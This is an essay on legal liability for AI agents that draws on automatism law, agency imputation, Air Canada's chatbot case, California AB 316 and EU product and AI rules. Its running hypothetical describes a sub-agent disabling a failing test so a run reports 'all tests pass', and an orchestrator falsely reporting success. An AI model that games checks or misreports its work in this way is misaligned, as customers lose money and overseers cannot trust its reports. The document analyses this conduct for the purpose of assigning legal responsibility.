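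Levy and Bayne reply that awake people also do much without reflection. In one of their examples, a man sees someone drop a fifty-dollar bill and pockets it before he has time to think. In another, a driver swerves into an embankment to avoid a child. We blame the man and praise the driver, although neither deliberated. We can't justify these judgments by saying that both could have deliberated, because the driver had no time. We also can't always trace responsibility to an earlier decision to form a habit, because some reactions are innate.

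They also consider whether automatism excuses because the act is out of character. Parks had no history of violence, but they think we would also excuse a violent man who had killed in his sleep. On their view, the loss of control excuses the person, and uncharacteristic behaviour is evidence of that loss. Courts use motive similarly, since a missing motive supports a claim of automatism but does not excuse anyone by itself.

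Levy and Bayne are concerned with control by the person as a whole, rather than by the brain's local routines for walking or steering. They distinguish the two by what happens when something goes wrong. An experienced driver who is thinking about dinner starts paying attention again when the car ahead brakes, but a sleepwalker who meets an obstacle does not regain conscious control and may become confused or aggressive. This explains how Parks could drive a car and still lack the relevant control. It also suggests asking whether an unexpected event would normally have brought the lorry driver's attention back, rather than whether he was steering.

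Other philosophers think the missing element is knowledge. They draw on Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves. You don't need to watch your hand to know that you are writing a letter. A sleepwalker has no such knowledge, and a person with alien hand syndrome has to look at the hand to find out what it is doing. On this view, neither is really acting. The theory fits the common-sense reaction that "he didn't know what he was doing". It also fits *R v Cottle* (1958), an influential New Zealand judgment that described automatism as action without any knowledge of acting.

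The lorry driver is a harder case for the knowledge theory. If he really was unaware of driving, the theory seems to excuse him, but English law does not. A defender of the theory could answer that he still knew he was driving to his destination and had lost track only of the details. Without an answer like this, the theory would excuse many accidents caused by inattention.

The control theory fits the decided cases better, since Canadian law makes voluntariness the key element and English law requires a total loss of control. But control and knowledge usually disappear together, so few cases test the theories separately. The feeling of control is a poor substitute for either control or knowledge because, as Levy and Bayne note, people can feel they are doing something that someone else is doing. Students who shared a computer mouse in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment felt this to some extent.

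### Proposals for reform

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, says in *The defence of insanity* that the case law on automatism is incoherent and produces results contrary to common sense. It also considers "insane" an outdated label for people with mental illness and a wrong one for people with epilepsy. In 2013 it published a discussion paper setting out possible changes and a summary for non-specialists, *Criminal Liability* (2013).

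The Commission proposed replacing the insanity verdict with "not criminally responsible by reason of a recognised medical condition". The verdict would require that the condition caused a total loss of a relevant capacity, such as the ability to control one's physical acts. People who totally lost control for some other reason could still receive a plain acquittal for automatism. Courts would ask whether a recognised medical condition caused the loss of control, and would not have to decide whether the cause was internal or external.

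The proposal still requires a total loss of control, which could be hard to apply. Claydon tests it on an American patient who developed a sexual interest in children as a brain tumour grew. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew, which is unusually strong evidence of a physical cause. But he knew that his behaviour was wrong and went to great lengths to hide it, so Claydon doubts that he had lost control totally. A scan can show that a defendant has a tumour, but the court would still have to judge from his behaviour how much control he had left.

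Parliament has not enacted the proposals. In a statement published by PoliticsHome, the Commission said that lawyers largely work round the problems and that reforming the rules on fitness to stand trial was more urgent. It has since put insanity and automatism back on its programme of work and plans to begin when it has the resources.

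## Who is responsible when an AI system cannot account for what it did

If the company in the payments repair asks its orchestrator what went wrong, the orchestrator can truthfully answer that it has no record of a disabled test or lost payments. A sleepwalker might give the police a similar answer. The automatism cases are a useful comparison because they also concern acts that nobody involved can explain from memory. But those courts were deciding whether to punish the person who had acted. Nobody will prosecute the orchestrator, and the people who built it, bought it and connected it to the payments data knew what they were doing at the time.

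### How far the comparison with automatism goes

| Idea in automatism law | Closest match in the payments repair | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior fault | Delegating work without a usable record of it | The company or the agent's developer |
| External cause | An import tool that drops records and returns "import completed" | The tool's supplier, or whoever connected it |
| Internal cause | A trained habit of disabling failing tests | The model's developer |

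Prior fault is the legal principle that applies most easily to AI systems. A driver who knows he is prone to seizures can be to blame for a crash he was unaware of, because he chose to drive. Similarly, the company chose to let an agent load its payments into a repaired service without comparing the data before and after, and the developer chose to design an orchestrator that sees only the closing message from each sub-agent. A court can judge both decisions without finding out what information any model had. It would ask what the people involved already knew about the risk. By late 2026 a developer could hardly claim to be unaware of it, given the published tests in which agents concealed gaps in their work. A small business that bought the agent might have a better excuse, much as the court in *Bailey* thought many diabetics would not know what a missed meal could do.

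In automatism law, an external cause ends the case against the defendant. Here, the import tool's failure may explain why the orchestrator reported success, but the company still wants to know who made the tool and who connected it without a check.

English courts treat epilepsy as an internal cause partly because it may cause harm again, and a habit stored in a model's weights is similar because it will recur in every copy of the model. But in another respect, a trained habit looks unlike automatism. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider software that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, without predicting the consequences. If such software displayed automatism, it could not act intentionally. They argue that it can act intentionally, because philosophers already count people's habits as intentional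 even when nobody deliberates over them. On this view, a sub-agent that disables any test that keeps failing is more like a driver who speeds out of habit than one who has a seizure.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay offer some evidence that agents act with purpose. They asked an agent to build a server with a login system, then introduced obstacles such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. Courts often infer purpose from such persistence. But the experiment counted only switches to another objective, so a sub-agent that disabled a test to get a clean run would also score as persistent, even though it had defeated the job's purpose.

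The comparison fits the orchestrator least well, because the orchestrator did not disable the test. It is more like a manager who never heard what a subordinate did, and the law has separate rules for managers.

An actor's unawareness can protect other people if their liability depends on the actor's wrongdoing. In the English civil case *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an undiagnosed tumour had lowered his blood sugar. The Court of Appeal held that he had not been negligent, so his employer did not have to pay either. Criminal law has a similar gap. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains that a person who encourages a crime is an accessory only if someone commits it. An AI system cannot legally commit a crime, so its owner cannot be an accessory to one. An owner who intended the harm is guilty anyway, as the user of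 a tool would be.

Most claims over a failed software job instead concern a broken contract, a defective product or the defendant's own carelessness, and the AI system's ignorance is not a defense to any of them.

### Companies that blame their AI system

Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,630 and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the correct rule.

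Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

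The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had been careful, not what the chatbot had known, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a wrong statement rather than a hidden act. But a company whose orchestrator wrongly told a customer that her refund had gone through would be in much the same position as Air Canada.

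Evidence also affected the outcome. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, although it was best placed to do so. The tribunal therefore assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline (an *adverse inference*) and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight before taxes and charges.

California has since barred defendants by statute from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025).

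This comes close to abolishing an automatism defence for machines, but it creates no new liability. The plaintiff still has to prove a claim, for instance under California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The statute also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). If the payments company sued the agent's developer in California, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the sub-agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the edit, or that the company's engineers should have reviewed the changed test file.

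### Defective products in the European Union

European law will soon make some compensation claims easier for people who cannot see how a product works. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if its product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect and causes damage, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer.

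The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this sort of damage.
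- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties, for example because the technology is complex, and shows that a defect is likely.

The last rule also lets courts presume that the defect caused the damage. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that deletes or withholds its execution log risks the presumption, but one that never kept a log has nothing to disclose and, on the wording, may escape this rule. The claimant would then have to rely on another rule, most likely the one for technical complexity. Courts have not yet had the chance to settle this.

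The directive does not help the payments company, because only natural persons can claim and it does not cover data or property used solely for professional purposes. A customer who missed a refund could not use it either, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not money that someone failed to receive. If the same agent had been tidying a family's photo collection and its import tool had dropped the wedding pictures, the family could claim. They could sue the agent's manufacturer even if another firm had made the tool, provided the manufacturer had built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The terms of service could not take away that right.

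A directive works through national laws, and some countries are late in passing them. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have covered businesses. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume causation in some cases, but the Commission later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing such rules back.

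### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires some systems to keep logs whether or not anyone sues. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A guide from the aai-institute gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems.

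These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, which covers quality management.

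The European Union's 2026 amendment also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An agent that repairs refund code would probably not count as high-risk in any case, so the AI Act would not require anyone to keep the log the payments company needs.

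Two other provisions could matter for agents that do count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its tool suppliers on the information and technical access it needs, although suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. Such an agreement could require an import tool to return the number of records it dropped. The AI Office, a European regulator, can also order companies under its supervision to retain data and explain their systems. Misleading answers can lead to fines, so a company would be taking a risk if it forwarded its orchestrator's account to the regulator without checking it.

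### Knowledge spread over several agents

Some legal rules depend on what a defendant knew. In the payments repair, the disabled test appeared in the sub-agent's transcript but not in the orchestrator's context, so it is unclear whether "the system" knew about it, let alone the company.

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. If a human employee learns something that matters to her job, courts generally treat her employer as knowing it, even if she tells nobody. Lawyers call this *imputing* her knowledge to the employer. Without this rule, employers could benefit from arranging to hear no bad news. The main exception is an employee who acts against the employer, such as one who hides a theft from it.

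Imputation can also apply when an agent delegates work. In law, a sub-agent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. The agent remains responsible to the client for the sub-agent's conduct, and the sub-agent's knowledge can count as the client's. If a human contractor had hired a freelancer who disabled the refund test, the contractor would be responsible to the company for it. If an outsider sued the company, a court might also treat the company as having known that the test was disabled.

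The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an AI sub-agent is not a sub-agent in the legal sense, and its transcript is more like a document in the company's files than an employee's knowledge. Courts might still hold that the company should have read the transcript.

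Judges have had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton cites, a fault on a Singapore trading platform led two programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The platform cancelled the trades and argued that the side that profited had known of the mistake. Nobody on that side had been watching, so most of the judges looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote the software and up to the time of the trades. They found he had not known of any such mistake, and the platform lost. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances.

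The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. It would reveal little about a language model, because the developers did not write a rule about disabling tests and may never have thought about it. Mance's question would be easier to answer, because a reasonable engineer who saw the sub-agent's edit would have known at once that "all tests pass" was misleading.

Sometimes no single person or agent knows all the relevant facts. Gervais and Nay point out that courts can convict a company by combining what several employees know, and call this an explicit legal fiction. The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge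 was the sum of what all its employees knew. The appeal court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge, like work, among their employees.

Other courts have resisted this collective knowledge doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court held that adding up employees' innocent knowledge could not prove that a company had knowingly made a false claim. In *Commonwealth Bank v Kojic* (2016), an Australian court would not combine what two bank officers knew to find that the bank had acted unconscionably. Critics object that under the doctrine, a company can be found to have known something that nobody in it realised. Supporters answer that without it, companies could escape liability by keeping each employee's knowledge incomplete.

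Suppose that in the payments repair, the sub-agent had read that the old service held 10,000 payments, and the orchestrator later read that the new one held 9,940. Each agent would have only one number, which would not show a loss by itself, but pooling the two would reveal that 60 payments were missing. If no agent had read either number, pooling would not help, because the system would have no information about the loss.

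In such a case, it seems more accurate to call the company careless than to say that it knew. Comparing two totals takes a line of code, and a court can criticise the company for leaving it out even if nobody noticed the difference. For crimes that require knowledge, prosecutors may instead argue *wilful blindness*. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact as the same as knowing it. A manager who switched off logging after a warning about disabled tests might fit that description, but one who never thought about logging would not.

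### Whether people can answer for everything

Gervais and Nay think existing law can attribute nearly everything an AI system does to people or companies. They argue that the law can settle who answers for an AI system's conduct without deciding whether the system should have legal rights and duties. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make with no human review. The decision to use the software for transactions supplies the necessary intent. Courts also hold companies responsible for acts of employees that the companies neither foresaw nor wanted. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system as an agent without legal personality and attribute its conduct to an identifiable human principal.

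This works well when someone clearly deployed the system, as Air Canada did, but it is harder when five parties each contributed something. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential act by an agent should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

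Others argue that sometimes nobody will be responsible because no person did anything wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap* in 2004. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, gives an example from German contract law in which an autonomous program breaks a contract. The program has no legal capacity to act, so it cannot be liable. If the operator shows that it breached no duty of its own, nobody is liable, and the other party bears the loss. Ashton describes a criminal version, the "hard AI crime", in which a system learns harmful conduct that its makers and owners did not instruct. They may have been negligent, but the most serious offences require intent.

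How often gaps in responsibility occur depends largely on how much care the law requires. If operators must keep records and check what their agents change, a company that did neither is responsible for breaching that duty. A gap remains if everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did something unforeseeable. Strict product liability can then compensate some victims without a finding of fault, but it cannot establish the guilty mind needed for a criminal conviction, and perhaps it should not. A sleepwalker who kills someone may also not be convicted.

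Waltermann argues that the law could hold an AI system responsible, alongside people and companies, though she adds that this does not mean it should. She rejects the common objection that an AI system isn't a "real" agent, because law is a human construction and already gives duties to companies, which have no minds. She also doubts that people are "real" agents in the sense the objection requires. She says the law can hold both people and an AI system responsible at once, in reply to the worry that people would use the system's liability to avoid their own.

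The law could hold the orchestrator itself liable, but the benefit is less clear. The orchestrator owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless someone had to fund or insure it. If the developer had to pay into a fund for this, the company would be no better off than if the developer were directly liable. Deterrence also has to act on people, because only they can decide to redesign what sub-agents send back. Gervais and Nay similarly conclude that attribution achieves in practice what legal personality for AI is supposed to achieve.

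### Blame for the nearest person

Attributing every act to a human also risks blaming whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, an operator with little control can absorb the blame for a complex system and protect the companies behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but had not identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her inattention gave the charge a basis, but her job was to watch a system that seldom needed her, and federal investigators also criticised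 Uber's safety culture.

In the payments repair, the person most directly involved might be an engineer who read "all tests pass" and approved the change. She could have opened the test file, but she had no more information about the edit than the orchestrator did, and the company had bought the agent so that she would not have to check every file. California's rule lets a developer cite her mistake as comparative fault, which is fair if she ignored a warning but less fair if the report gave her none.

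Contracts can shift losses the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer, and that the Product Liability Directive will not change this because it covers injury, not lost money. Large customers can negotiate better terms or insist on access to the logs, but small ones usually have to accept what the supplier offers.

### Who answers for the disabled test and the dropped records

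Suppose a customer of the payments company never receives a refund. Her claim is against the company, which owed her the money, whether an employee, an agent or a faulty tool lost the record. The harder disputes come later, when the company tries to recover its costs.

The company would probably try to hold the agent's developer responsible for the disabled test. It could argue that an agent sold for repairing code should not hide a failing test, and that the product was built so that the orchestrator received no report of the change. The developer might reply that the company's engineers approved the change, or that the contract limits its liability. If the company had assembled the system itself from a general-purpose model and its own instructions, much of this argument would apply to the company instead.

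The tool's supplier is the natural party to blame for the dropped records, since its tool returned "import completed" when the import was not complete. The agent's developer may share the blame if it supplied the tool as part of its product. The company may also share the blame if it kept no backup.

Each claimant has to show that its account is more likely than not. Suppose there are three equally plausible reasons for the missing payments: a fault in the import tool, an earlier bug in the old service, and a mistake by an employee. Each is about 33% likely, so the company cannot prove its case against the tool's supplier or anyone else. Record counts from just before and just after the import could settle the matter. If the count fell from 10,000 to 9,940, the tool would be by far the most likely cause.

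| Claim | A full log exists | Nobody kept a log | The defendant withholds its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer against company, for the refund | It shows whether the company had her payment | She relies on receipts and bank statements | The court may infer that the log supports her |
| Company against developer, for the disabled test | It shows which agent edited the file, and on what instructions | The company may be unable to rule out its own staff | The court may infer that the log shows the sub-agent's edit |
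| Company against tool supplier, for the dropped records | Counts before and after tie the loss to the import | The loss could have happened earlier | The court may infer that the log shows the fault |

A missing log therefore hurts whichever side needs it, often the side that suffered the loss. Courts can reduce this harm by treating the lack of a log as carelessness in itself, but they would first have to decide that a careful business keeps one. Until they do, or until lawmakers extend logging duties to ordinary agents, the company's best protection is its contract with the developer, which can require the developer to record every sub-agent's edits and every tool's results, keep those records for an agreed period, and accept that any gap counts against the developer.
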